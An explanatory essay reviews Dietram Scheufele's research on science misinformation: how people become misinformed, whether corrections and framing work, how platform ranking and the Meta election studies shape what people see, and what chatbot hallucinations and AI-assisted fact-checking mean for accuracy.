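# Dietram Scheufele on science misinformation and what it implies for generative AI

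## How do people come to be misinformed about science?

Dietram Scheufele is a communication scholar who studies how people form beliefs about science, including false ones. According to his website, he moved to Arizona State University in August 2026 after more than 25 years on the faculties of Cornell University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he held the Taylor-Bascom chair. A profile by the European Science-Media Hub lists him as a principal investigator at the Morgridge Institute for Research. He co-edited a special issue of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on misinformation, which grew out of a colloquium on the "science of science communication", according to the Wisconsin–Madison news site eCALS. His work bears on generative AI because he treats false beliefs as a product of the whole information environment, which now includes chatbots.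 His consulting clients include DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which is relevant when he comments on AI.

Researchers use the main terms of this field loosely. The senses that matter for Scheufele's work are these:

- Misinformation is any claim that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the intention behind it.
- Disinformation is a false claim that someone spreads in order to deceive.
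- The deficit model is the assumption that people doubt science because they lack knowledge, so that more information will cure the doubt.
- Motivated reasoning is judging evidence by whether it suits what one already believes or the group one belongs to.
- Framing is presenting the same information in different ways, which can lead to different reactions.
- An infodemic is an overabundance of true and false information during an epidemic, a World Health Organization term that Scheufele, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Misinformation about science in the public sphere*, quote.
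- An information ecosystem is the set of media, platforms, algorithms, institutions and people through which information reaches the public.
- Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or other content on request, such as chatbots built on large language models.
- A hallucination is a false but plausible statement or reference that a generative AI system produces.

People can become misinformed about science by holding the same belief for years while the best available evidence changes. In their report *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, say that claims are judged by the weight of accepted scientific evidence "at the time", and that the verdict on a claim can change as evidence accumulates.

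### The 2019 account

Scheufele's fullest account of how people come to be misinformed is *Science audiences, misinformation, and fake news* (2019), a paper with Nicole Krause. Scheufele and Krause reviewed existing research and ran no experiment of their own, so their account is only as strong as the studies they reviewed. They argue that being misinformed depends on a person's ability and motivation to spot falsehoods, and also on group and societal conditions that affect whether the person comes across correct information at all.

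Some Americans believe that it is better to develop immunity by catching a disease than by vaccination. In an older survey that the Annenberg Public Policy Center published as *How trust in experts and media use affect acceptance of common anti-vaccination claims*, 19% of respondents rated that claim very or somewhat accurate. Misinformation about vaccines predates social media. The National Academies date it to the invention of the smallpox vaccine in the late 18th century.

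In its summary of the 2019 paper, the Association of Science Communicators describes the blurry line between being misinformed and being uninformed as the paper's starting point. A parent who has never thought about natural immunity and guesses when a pollster calls is uninformed, while one who is sure that catching measles is the better route to immunity is misinformed. Both may pick the same wrong option, and a pollster who only marks answers right or wrong cannot tell them apart. Schulz and Nakamoto (2025), in *Understanding health knowledge failures*, argue for measuring being uninformed and being misinformed separately, because people who are uncertain and people who believe something objectively wrong respond differently to communication. The uncertain parent may need only a clear leaflet, but the confident one has to give up a belief.

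*It's not my consensus*, an article on scientific illiteracy in the United States, reports a survey that asked people separately what most scientists think and what they themselves believe. Some respondents did not recognize that scientists agreed, while others recognized the agreement but rejected it. Religiosity and party loyalty affected both patterns across 11 issues. The second group already knew what scientists think, so their disagreement is hard to explain with the deficit model.

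The title of the 2019 paper also mentions "fake news", which is narrower than misinformation. Researchers at the time usually used the term for fabricated content that looks like news but lacks a newsroom's editorial norms and checks. Gawronski, Ng and Luke quote this 2018 definition in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation* and add that most misinformation falls outside it, because most sources of false claims do not pretend to be news outlets.

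Scheufele and Krause begin their account of the individual with the ability to recognize misinformation. The natural immunity claim is tempting because it contains something true: infection often does leave a person immune. But it omits that the person has to have the disease first. To notice the omission, a parent needs to know some biology or be in the habit of asking what a comparison leaves out. Science educators have called for more science literacy for reasons like this, but Sharon and Baram-Tsabari (2020) point out in *Can science literacy help individuals identify misinformation in everyday life?* that it is not clear which components of science literacy would help.

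In *Misplaced trust*, O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021) found that trust in science can foster belief in pseudoscience, and that critical evaluation offers some protection. They ran four preregistered experiments with online US samples of 532, 472, 605 and 382 people. Their findings suggest that a parent who trusts science could fall for the natural immunity claim if it came with enough talk of antibodies.

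Motivation also matters, because a parent who is able to find the flaw in the claim may not want to look for it. The Association of Science Communicators, citing Scheufele and Krause, says that people are more likely to believe a claim they hear repeatedly and that anger makes them more vulnerable to misinformation. *Emotions, Partisanship, and Misperceptions*, Weeks's earlier experiment on political claims, suggests how anger does this. Anger pushed people toward judging uncorrected falsehoods along party lines, while anxiety sometimes made their initial beliefs depend more on the information around them.

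Suppose the parent in the example once felt brushed off by a doctor and is still angry about it. The claim about natural immunity now appeals to them for a reason unrelated to immunology, and hearing it for the fifth time at the school gate also makes it familiar. The Annenberg survey partly fits this story. People with low trust in medical authorities were often the same people who believed vaccine misinformation, across demographic groups and political beliefs. But this is a correlation, so distrust may lead people to believe the misinformation, or the misinformation may lead them to distrust medical authorities.

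Beyond what happens in the parent's own mind, Scheufele and Krause ask whether the parent ever encounters a correction. They focus on individual citizens but argue that understanding how people process information requires looking at their social networks and the wider information ecosystem. At the group level, the parent's friends may share the belief, so they pass on stories that support it and offer no corrections. At the societal level, there may be no local reporter covering health, or no clinic nearby where someone has time to talk. The National Academies have since added that communities differ in how likely they are to come across accurate science, which sources they trust, and whether they can act on what they learn, and that social, legal and political forces affect all of this.

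In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues used nationally representative survey and behavioral data from around the 2020 and 2022 US elections to study the myth of widespread voter fraud. They found that heavily skewed online news diets were rare, but that news coverage questioning the fraud claims still often failed to reach the public. At the group level, inattention is therefore a more plausible reason for missing a correction than an echo chamber in which people see only what their own side publishes. Although the study covered only elections, inattention is hardly limited to politics. In the Annenberg survey, mistaken beliefs about vaccines were remarkably persistent over five months. That could mean that few people saw a correction, or that people saw corrections and kept their beliefs.

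Scheufele and Krause end with three research priorities, some of which echo *Communicating Science Effectively*, a 2017 National Academies report whose committee Scheufele served as vice chair. The first is a systems approach, which in the vaccine case would mean studying the parent, the friends, the clinic and the platform together rather than just testing the wording of a leaflet. The second is more systematic analysis of science communication in new media. The third is a renewed focus on audiences that science communication has traditionally underserved, whose problem may be that nobody has offered them good information in a form they can use.

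Research on new media has since become harder. According to the National Academies, the number of research projects using social media data fell dramatically after X, formerly Twitter, changed its rules on data access. They also see a critical need to extend research to radio, television and podcasts.

### Is the problem ability or motivation?

If people were misinformed mainly because they lacked ability, education should bring them closer to the scientific consensus. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) provided a well-known early test of that idea in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*. They used the General Social Survey, a nationally representative survey of Americans, to examine beliefs on six issues: evolution, climate change, genetically modified food, the Big Bang, nanotechnology and stem cell research. They used three measures of education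 (general schooling, science education and score on a science literacy test). For each issue, they tested whether the gap between liberals and conservatives, or between more and less fundamentalist respondents, was wider among the better educated.

On four issues, beliefs were more polarized among people with more education, by at least some of the measures. The odds that a respondent accepted human evolution, for example, fell with each step toward the conservative end of the political scale. They fell more steeply among people with a science education, for whom the multiplier for each step was about 24% smaller than for people without one. The pattern did not appear for nanotechnology or genetically modified foods, which have caused controversy in the United States but have not become part of its larger political and religious conflicts.

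This weakens the deficit model but does not completely refute it. Higher literacy scores were associated with acceptance of the scientific consensus on the Big Bang, evolution and nanotechnology, while trust in the scientific community was associated with acceptance on all six issues. The climate change result deserves much less weight than it usually gets, because it comes from only 141 people, compared with 2,058 for evolution and the Big Bang.

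The pattern also doesn't prove motivated reasoning. Drummond and Fischhoff give two possible explanations for it. Educated people may be better at finding arguments for what they already want to believe. Or education may make people more confident, regardless of how much they know, and so push them to more extreme positions. A survey taken at a single point in time can't show which explanation is correct.

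The evidence on numeracy, a related skill, is also mixed. In *The role of motivated science reception and numeracy*, Hutmacher and colleagues (2021) review some studies in which people who are good with numbers understand health risks better, and others in which numeracy increases motivated reasoning, especially when political identity is at stake. In their own research, set in the COVID-19 pandemic, numeracy reduced biased evaluation of scientific findings.

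In an experiment reported in *Educating for Democracy in a Partisan Age*, Kahne and Bowyer showed simulated online posts on controversial issues to 2,101 Americans aged 15 to 27. Participants' judgments of a post's accuracy depended more on whether it agreed with their prior position than on whether it contained an inaccurate statement. Political knowledge did not improve those judgments.

Gawronski and colleagues go further by measuring ability and motivation separately in the same people. They borrow signal detection theory, which describes how well someone tells a signal from noise. Let H be the share of true statements that a person accepts as true, and FA (for "false alarms") the share of false statements that the person accepts as true. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Truth sensitivity, the ability part, is then

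d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

and the threshold for calling something true is

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)].

A person with a low c readily judges statements to be true. Partisan bias, the motivational part, shows up as a lower c for statements that suit the person's politics than for those that don't.

In an invented example, a reader accepts 90% of true statements and 50% of false ones when the statements favor the reader's side, but only 50% of true statements and 10% of false ones when they are unwelcome. Truth sensitivity is 1.28 in both cases, while the threshold for accepting a statement rises from −0.64 for welcome statements to +0.64 for unwelcome ones. A reader who is fairly good at telling true statements from false ones can therefore still believe half of the welcome falsehoods.

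Across four preregistered experiments with 2,423 people, Gawronski and colleagues found that participants had a considerable ability to distinguish true from false political statements (truth sensitivity). Participants also showed a strong partisan bias, and the size of a person's bias was unrelated to their truth sensitivity. Low truth sensitivity and partisan bias both contributed to believing and sharing false statements, but bias was the stronger and more reliable predictor. Reflecting more while reading improved truth sensitivity. Bias rose with people's confidence, which is consistent with Drummond and Fischhoff's second explanation. Whether a statement was true made little difference to whether people shared it.

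Showing participants the statements without any source was a strength of the design. Many earlier studies paired false stories with dubious websites and true ones with mainstream outlets, so a participant could score well by recognizing the outlet.

These results support Scheufele and Krause in treating ability and motivation as distinct causes. They also raise a problem with describing these as the ability and motivation to spot *falsehoods*. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* that uses the same signal detection framework, makes this objection directly. It argues that people are quite good at telling true from false, that partisan bias is pervasive, and that skepticism toward unwelcome truths is much more pronounced than gullibility toward welcome falsehoods. If that is right, a good deal of error about science does not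 require misinformation. For example, a parent who never believed that catching measles is better than vaccination may still dismiss an accurate report that the vaccine is safe. Teaching that parent to be more suspicious of everything would raise the threshold c, and the parent would reject more accurate reports as well as more false ones.

Gawronski and colleagues studied political statements, and science may be different. Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, a survey of 3,025 Italians representative of the country by gender, age and area. They randomly assigned each participant to one topic (vaccinations for 1,003 people, climate change for 1,029 and the war in Ukraine for 993) and asked whether each of six headlines about it was real or fake news.

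Participants with right-wing, populist or conspiracist views generally did worse, which fits a motivational account. So did people who take little pleasure in thinking hard, which suggests that ability, or at least effort, also matters. People with a weaker desire for definite answers did worse too. Bertolotti and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, reasoning that people who want a definite answer may also fear getting it wrong and so take more care, rather than accepting the first answer available.

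People also did better with headlines about the war than with those about vaccines or climate change. Bertolotti and colleagues had predicted this because fewer people have scientific or medical training, and because people are more used to watching for political propaganda than for false science. Ability therefore plays a larger role in science than the political experiments alone would suggest. But the comparison rests on only six headlines per topic, and the researchers checked their final set on 22 volunteers, so some of the difference may come from the particular headlines they chose.

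## Does correcting false claims about science work?

The special issue of PNAS that Scheufele co-edited began as a colloquium in Irvine, California, in April 2019. By the time it appeared in April 2021, COVID-19 had come to dominate the subject, and Scheufele and colleagues devoted much of their introduction to the pandemic. They began by noting that after one year, PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, listed more than 100,000 publications on COVID-19. That was ten times as many as for Ebola or Zika, and nearly as many as researchers had produced in 200 years of work on influenza.

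Some people saw the crisis mainly as one of misinformation, and the World Health Organization warned of an infodemic. Scheufele and his co-editors thought it was more complicated, partly because the science was moving so fast. Influential journals published studies and soon retracted them. Scientists also had to correct claims they knew to be false by citing research so new that later findings might contradict it.

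At the end of the introduction, Scheufele and colleagues call on scholars, educators, activists, public servants and philanthropists to negotiate moral and financial trade-offs together, alongside the scientific work. For example, epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but that estimate can't determine how much lost schooling is acceptable in return. The co-editors also hoped that researchers and practitioners would work more closely on the "causes and cures for misinformation", though two years later Scheufele and two other colleagues put the word "curing" in quotation marks.

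### The case against "curing" misinformation

In *The “Infodemic” Infodemic*, Krause, Freiling and Scheufele (2022) criticize much of the research on misinformation. Many of the studies are laboratory experiments with captive audiences, which reveal little about whether an intervention would last or work on a large scale. They also think that many researchers underestimate how hard it is to judge whether a scientific claim is accurate. The science may be uncertain, and politics and the media add further error.

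Freiling, Krause and Scheufele (2023) returned to this problem in *Science and Ethics of "Curing" Misinformation*, with an example from the pandemic. They write that Donald Trump made misleading claims about the benefits of hydroxychloroquine, and that fact-checkers quickly debunked them, relying on an article in the *Lancet*. The article was later retracted, which led some of Trump's defenders to dismiss the fact-checks as political attacks. A later study found that the drug did not reduce the risk of hospitalization for COVID-19, so the fact-checkers had reached the right conclusion from bad evidence.

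Freiling and colleagues conclude that when the science is very uncertain, the benefits of fact-checking may not outweigh the damage to scientific authority. But they don't measure that damage or weigh it against the harm of leaving the claim unchallenged while people sought out a drug that would not help them. The example seems to me to support a narrower rule, that a correction should be no more certain than the evidence behind it. A correction that said "Nobody has shown that this works" would still have been accurate after the retraction.

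In their 2023 article, Freiling and colleagues also question how serious the problem is. In April 2022 Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, tweeted that he believed misinformation was "now our leading cause of death". They reply that there was no reliable body of evidence that misinformation had become more widespread, or that it causes harmful behavior rather than merely accompanying it.

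They also want scientists to distinguish scientific questions from policy questions. Whether a COVID-19 vaccine is safe for children between 5 and 12 is a scientific question, but democratic institutions have to decide if elementary schools should require it, and they have to consider values and social norms as well as evidence. They think scientists who don't make this distinction risk losing public support, especially among some partisan groups.

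Freiling and colleagues most sharply criticize psychological inoculation, in which communicators warn people about a false claim before they encounter it and then refute it. For example, a communicator might warn people about a petition in which 31,000 scientists supposedly deny human-caused global warming, then tell them that 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are causing it. The researchers object that institutions use this method to decide for the public, without its consent, which claims deserve a hearing. They add that scientists may occasionally inoculate people against a claim that later turns out to be partly true.

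The objection about consent is weaker than it looks. Freiling and colleagues describe inoculation as starting with an open warning and continuing with a factual argument, which the audience is free to reject. They also recommend framing, which people don't normally consent to either. They approvingly cite pandemic data showing that conservatives were much more likely to support vaccine "verification" than vaccine "passports", but people who hear "verification" aren't told that a communicator chose the word because "passport" was unpopular.

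They are less strict about nudging, which means arranging a choice so that people tend to choose a particular option, such as making organ donation the default when people get a driver's license. They think nudging people to wear masks during the pandemic was probably justified, but that scientists who do the nudging themselves risk their reputations.

Trust in science fell in these years. According to the National Academies, confidence in the scientific community dropped from 48% in 2021 to 38% in 2022 in the General Social Survey. In Pew surveys, the share of US adults who thought science had a mostly positive effect on society fell from 73% in 2019 to 57% in 2023. Neither series shows whether clumsy corrections contributed to the decline, and it is unclear whether the decline will last.

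### An experiment on side effects

Scheufele and his colleagues have directly tested one way that correcting a false claim might do harm. *Collateral damage from debunking mRNA vaccine misinformation* (Krause, Beets and colleagues, 2023) examines the correction that mRNA vaccines do not contain live virus. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that cells use to make a viral protein. The correction is true, but it might lead people to think that vaccines containing live virus are dangerous, and the standard measles vaccine contains a weakened live virus.

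SciCommBites' *Myth‑Busting Misfire*, a summary of the experiment, gives the design. The researchers divided 430 people, a representative sample of the US population, equally into three groups:

- One group read a description of mRNA technology with a correction closely modeled on the World Health Organization's website.
- Another read the same correction with an added statement that other vaccines use live viruses safely.
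- A control group read about mRNA technology without any correction.

Both corrections reduced belief that mRNA vaccines contain live virus. The original correction also led people with low acceptance of vaccines to see live vaccines as a greater risk to society, but it did not make participants more opposed to live vaccines. The added statement reduced this side effect.

This evidence is useful but modest. Each group had only about 143 people, and the effect appeared among the few who had low acceptance of vaccines. The researchers say the results offer "some support" for their hypothesis. The remedy also took only one extra sentence. I read the experiment as a reason to test corrections for side effects before publishing them, as the researchers also recommend, but not as a reason to stop correcting false claims.

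### Does more evidence harden skeptics?

Scheufele returned to the subject in July 2026, in the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication*. The site's editors claim in their introduction that more evidence often makes a skeptical public "sit tighter". Scheufele himself makes the milder claim that communicators can't just put facts in front of people, and that the facts should at least not seem to conflict with the audience's views. He considers the deficit model thoroughly discredited, and says the real issue is acting on knowledge rather than having it.

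The editors' version resembles what psychologists call a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief it targets. The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who ran five experiments in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some articles included a correction. In two of the experiments, the correction increased belief in the claim among the students most inclined to accept it.

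Nyhan himself now thinks people made far too much of this result. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), published in the special issue that Scheufele co-edited, he reviews the later research and concludes that backfire is extremely rare. Other researchers ran a large replication and found no backfire in numerous experiments. Meta-analyses show that corrections moderately improve the accuracy of beliefs, though they work less well on real-world politics, and publication bias may inflate the estimates.

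A 2017 study found that correcting a vaccine myth could backfire, because repeating the myth made it more familiar. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) tried to replicate the finding in *Correcting vaccine misinformation* and failed. Repetition can make a claim more believable, as the previous section explained, but that doesn't mean a correction should avoid mentioning the claim it corrects.

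Nyhan argues that false beliefs last because the effects of corrections often fade, while politicians and the media keep repeating the claims. After Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, the share of Americans who accepted that he was born in the United States rose. By 2012, that share had fallen back to its earlier level.

Corrections also miss many of the people who need them. Before the 2016 US election, fewer than half of the Americans who visited an untrustworthy website also visited a major national fact-checking site. Of those who read an article that fact-checkers had examined, only 3% also read the fact-check. Nyhan therefore recommends discouraging political leaders from making false claims or tying them to group identities. This fits Scheufele's view that communicators should look beyond the individual, even though Nyhan rejects backfire as the explanation.

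*Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023) provides some of the best evidence on vaccines. In experiments with 10,600 people, corrections raised the accuracy of beliefs by 0.16 on a 4-point scale, while misinformation lowered it by 0.09. Two weeks later, 39% of the improvement remained, or about 0.06 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.06). The researchers found no evidence that either corrections or misinformation changed people's intention to get vaccinated.

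These results support Scheufele's view that there is a gap between what people know and what they do. They also fit his doubts about whether misinformation drives behavior, although a single exposure in a survey is weak evidence about the effect of hearing the same claim for years. They do not support the idea that facts make skeptics more sure of their views.

The way a communicator explains the facts may affect how long a correction lasts. Jamieson and colleagues (2025), in *Using a mental model approach to undercut the effects of exposure*, tested explanations of how mRNA vaccines work and how cells protect their DNA. The explanations did not explicitly mention the false claim that the vaccine becomes part of a person's DNA. They worked whether people saw them before or after the misinformation, perhaps slightly better before. In one study, some of the benefits lasted two months.

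Conversations with chatbots provide stronger evidence that facts can change people's minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later.

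The researchers then tested why the dialogues worked. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the chatbot's instructions and found that it no longer worked when told to persuade people without facts and evidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested whether people were persuaded because they regard a machine as more objective than a person. The dialogues still reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought they were talking to a human.

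Unlike a leaflet or fact-check written for everyone, a chatbot can respond to the particular reasons a person gives. This may be why people who had presumably heard the official account many times still changed their minds. But the 2022 objection about captive audiences applies here too, because the participants had agreed to take part in a study. People who never read fact-checks may not ask a chatbot to challenge their beliefs either.

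### Framing and the study of 80 countries

If facts alone are not enough, Scheufele's main advice is to frame them around the audience's values. In the 2026 interview, he cites American conservatives who talk about "global competitiveness" and "energy independence" instead of climate change. He says both approaches lead to identical policy outcomes. That is doubtful, because a government can pursue energy independence by drilling for more oil at home. Framing a policy this way also changes the reason for it, and people who accept a different reason may prefer a different policy.

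He also says a study across more than 80 countries found that most official communication during the pandemic emphasized losses, "the exact opposite of what social science recommends". He doesn't name the study, but the closest match is an experiment in 84 countries by Dorison, Coles and colleagues (2022), *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety*. If he meant this study, he misdescribed it.

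Between April and September 2020, Dorison and colleagues ran an experiment in which 15,929 people read health recommendations adapted from the World Health Organization. Some participants read that they could protect themselves and others by following four steps (a gain frame). Others read that they could endanger themselves and others by not following them (a loss frame). The researchers did not survey official messages, but the example they give of one, "Wear a mask. Save lives" from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is a gain frame.

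The loss frame made people more anxious than the gain frame did, with averages of 2.58 and 2.30 on a 5-point scale. It made almost no difference to anything else. Intentions to follow the guidelines differed by 0.03 on a 7-point scale, and the share of people who wanted more information differed by 1.2 percentage points. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Intentions had little room to rise, since they already averaged 6.47 out of 7. More than a quarter of participants could not correctly identify which kind of message they had read, and the experiment tested a single exposure rather than months of public messaging. Even so, the result supports using gain frames because they cause less anxiety, but it gives no sign that they persuade more people.

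Other researchers disagree about whether the evidence supports using gain frames. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites meta-analyses in their favor and argues that frightening messages rarely change behavior as intended. *Persuasiveness of Public Health Communication During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes the evidence on gain and loss frames as mixed. None of this research tests Scheufele's broader advice about values, because messages about protecting oneself and messages about endangering oneself appeal to the same value.

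### Explaining how science corrects itself

Scheufele says in the interview that scientists were under pressure during the pandemic to correct claims they knew were wrong, such as that drinking bleach offered protection, with science they weren't sure would turn out to be right. He and his co-editors made the same point in 2021. Bleach is a poor example, though, because nobody needed new research to know that drinking it is dangerous. Hydroxychloroquine is a much better one, because researchers were still testing it. His argument for restraint applies to claims like that, not to claims about bleach or the claim that catching measles is better than vaccination.

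For unsettled questions, Scheufele recommends communicating the "epistemic integrity" of science, by which he means explaining how researchers produce, test and revise findings instead of promising that any one finding is certain. He worries about people who hear that coffee is good for them one day and bad the next, and conclude that science is unreliable. They would be less likely to draw that conclusion if they expected findings to be revised.

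The interview includes no test of this advice. The National Academies cite survey evidence that people who understand science as a process have more confidence that scientists act in the public interest. That is encouraging, but it is a correlation, and people with that confidence may pay more attention to science. The committee also warns that neither trust in science nor science literacy has a simple, consistent relationship with whether people use scientific information in their decisions.

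The committee also says in its 2025 report that efforts against misinformation have to take account of inequality. When a community's distrust comes from experience, the committee says, the right intervention may be a change in practice or policy rather than persuasion. Black Americans, for example, have faced medical experimentation and unequal access to treatment. Language is another obstacle. Platforms in the United States concentrate on flagging misinformation in English, and public health agencies and others rarely translate good information, so many people who speak other languages have little to rely on.

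Freiling and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2023. They note that expectant African American mothers die at up to three times the rate of white mothers, and argue that current inequities like this may explain distrust of medicine better than historical mistreatment. They call attempts to rebuild trust through outreach alone "disingenuous at best". They also point out that people with more education and income usually benefit most from health information campaigns, so a successful campaign can widen the gap in knowledge. The physician Nwanaji-Enwerem (2023) replied to their article in *Response to “Science and Ethics of ‘Curing’ Misinformation”*, stressing that trust between individual people is one of the most important conditions for science to benefit society.

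## How do platforms and chatbots change what people hear about science?

A correction only works on people who see it, and on social media the platform's software largely determines who does. Brossard and Scheufele (2022), in *The chronic growing pains of communicating science online*, called this filtering a much bigger problem for science than misinformation. Krause, Freiling and Scheufele (2025), in *Our changing information ecosystem for science and why it matters*, developed the argument and added that outside researchers can't properly test it because the platforms control the data.

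### Why feeds put science at a disadvantage

Platforms earn money from attention, so their software predicts which posts will keep each user clicking, sharing or scrolling, and shows those first. Suppose a health department posts that the measles vaccine is far safer than measles and lists the risks of each. The same day, a parent posts about a frightening night after a child's injection. The parent's story is likely to draw more reactions, so the software shows it to more people, who react in turn. The department's post attracts little early interest, so few people see it, although nobody judged it false or removed it.

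Users may prefer fact-checked material, but they have no way to tell the ranking software, which responds to clicks and time spent, according to *The Missing Link*, an article on quality standards for online content. Building a following also helps less than one might expect, because only 7% of the content on Instagram and 17% on Facebook comes from friends or accounts that the user follows. *Good science, poor visibility?* applies the argument to research on diet and exercise, where a useful report has to explain how a program works and for whom, which is hard to fit into a post that people will stop scrolling for.

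The disadvantage probably differs by audience. Brossard and Scheufele argue that the algorithms that bring science enthusiasts to a scientist's account also steer the scientist's posts away from everyone else.

All this is plausible, but it is mostly inferred from how feeds work. Brossard and Scheufele also wrote that polarized attitudes to vaccines and climate change grow in "separate echo chambers", but the evidence for that is weak. A literature review by the Reuters Institute at Oxford found that echo chambers are much less widespread than people assume. It found no support for the "filter bubble" hypothesis that algorithms shut people in with views they already hold. It also found little research on echo chambers in discussions of science, so that question remains fairly open. People may also miss good information because they scroll past it, as the earlier findings on inattention suggest.

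To separate the algorithm's effect from that of users' own choices, a researcher needs to know which posts were available, which ones each user saw, and what the user did next. Ideally, the researcher would also change the ranking for a random group of users and compare the results. Only the platform can provide all of this. Outsiders usually work through an application programming interface (API), which answers requests such as "find all posts with the keyword 'AI'". The University of Utah's *‘The elephant in the room’ for science communication*, a summary of the 2025 paper, notes that platforms process the data in unknown ways before handing it over. Access has also worsened. According to Political Communication Report's *Data Constraints and the Future of Political Communication Research* (2026), Meta replaced its CrowdTangle tool with a library that researchers can use only inside a restricted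 "clean room".

Krause, Freiling and Scheufele propose five remedies:

- Researchers should obtain unfiltered platform data, under arrangements that protect companies' proprietary information.
- They should study the information ecosystem as a social system, since people carry what they read from one platform to another and most studies cover only one.
- They should not leave core research tasks to platforms. If a company selects the data for a study of misinformation, it may use a different definition from the researchers'.
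- They should settle the ethical problems, especially how to get users' informed consent without changing the behavior under study.
- They should move quickly and productively, with bodies such as the National Academies bringing companies, researchers and the public together.

The first remedy is the hardest because researchers can't carry it out on their own. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to internal data. Heiss and Freiling (2026) report in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* that many platforms have read the rules narrowly and delayed or rejected applications without clear reasons.

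### The dispute over studies done with Meta

The best data so far came from a collaboration between Meta and academics during the 2020 US election. The researchers changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts for some users and measured the effects. UT Austin's announcement *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) reported that algorithms strongly affected what people saw, but changing them for a few months did not change people's political attitudes.

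Krause, Freiling and Scheufele strongly criticized such work, writing that it gave industry partners control over how variables were coded. They also described it as part of Meta's investment in research that would absolve its platforms of responsibility. Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, who both worked on the Meta project, responded in a letter to PNAS, *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025). They agree that companies have too much power over data, but they reject both descriptions of the research.

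*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that when academics rely on a platform's own classifiers (the software that sorts posts into categories), others can't replicate their findings, and reviewers can't judge the work if the academics don't disclose this. It also points out that Meta made emergency "break glass" changes to its algorithm while the researchers were collecting data, and that the original publications did not explicitly mention these changes.

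The second point is more serious. University College Dublin, where a researcher studied the episode, says Meta introduced 63 such changes from about the start of November 2020 to make untrustworthy news less visible. One of the experiments compared people who kept Facebook's normal ranking with people who saw posts in chronological order. If the normal ranking was showing less misinformation than usual at the time, the comparison made the algorithm look better at limiting misinformation than it usually was. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center, says Meta returned to the old algorithm in March 2021. Meta says it told the researchers about the changes at the time.

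But the reply's arguments don't establish every claim in the original paper. Using a company's classifier is a real weakness, but it doesn't mean the company decided how to code the study's variables. The charge about Meta's purpose would need evidence of what Meta intended. Heiss and Freiling make a more careful case, although Freiling also co-wrote the 2025 paper. They say they are not criticizing the academics, who appointed an independent observer, and focus on how nobody could repeat the work without Meta's cooperation. They also show that Meta publicly cited the results to argue that there was little evidence its platforms alone caused harmful polarization.

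UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) supports the wider concern about industry influence. It describes an analysis of articles in *Science*, *Nature*, PNAS and related journals, which also found that studies with industry ties were more likely to focus on particular topics. That doesn't show that their findings are wrong, but it could leave some questions little studied. The Meta experiments were about politics, so even a perfect version of them would not show how ranking affects what people believe about vaccines or the climate.

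### From ranking posts to writing answers

Unlike a feed, which selects from what people have posted, a chatbot writes its own answer. Scheufele and 17 co-authors, led by the computer scientist Isabelle Augenstein, examined what this means for accuracy in an early paper, *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. The paper describes two kinds of risk. Chatbots make false statements in fluent, confident prose, and a user who gets good answers on one subject may trust them too much on another. People can also deliberately use chatbots to mass-produce convincing falsehoods and fake profiles.

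Augenstein, Scheufele and their co-authors also wrote that language models can help with fact-checking by picking out claims worth checking, finding earlier fact-checks of the same claims and gathering evidence. But their paper cited an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence is ineffective and potentially harmful for fact checking*. In the experiment, ChatGPT correctly identified most false headlines, yet seeing its verdicts did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly labeled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less.

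The technology has improved a great deal since then. Chatbots now routinely search the web before answering, and *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of automated fact-checking, describes systems that plan a check in several steps. The dialogues on conspiracy theories described in the previous section also showed that facts from a chatbot can change people's minds.

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of the academic references it gave. The questions were about topics with a broad scientific consensus, which are the easiest case. Searching the web creates a different kind of error, because the system can repeat false stories it finds there. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which puts an AI-written summary above search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

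Anqi Shao's main argument is about how to classify hallucinations. Shao starts from Scheufele and Krause's broad 2019 definition of misinformation, which can include hallucinations even though an AI system has no beliefs and no intention to deceive. Shao traces hallucinations to flawed training data, an opaque training process and weak checks on the output, whereas human misinformation is usually explained by bias, motivated reasoning or deceit.

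The classification works except when a chatbot confidently answers a question that science hasn't settled, a case Shao doesn't discuss. Such an answer may not contradict any good evidence, but it is still misleading because it hides the uncertainty. Shao also isn't entirely consistent, calling hallucinations "a distinct form of misinformation" at the start and "conceptually different from misinformation" at the end. The first description fits the 2019 definition better.

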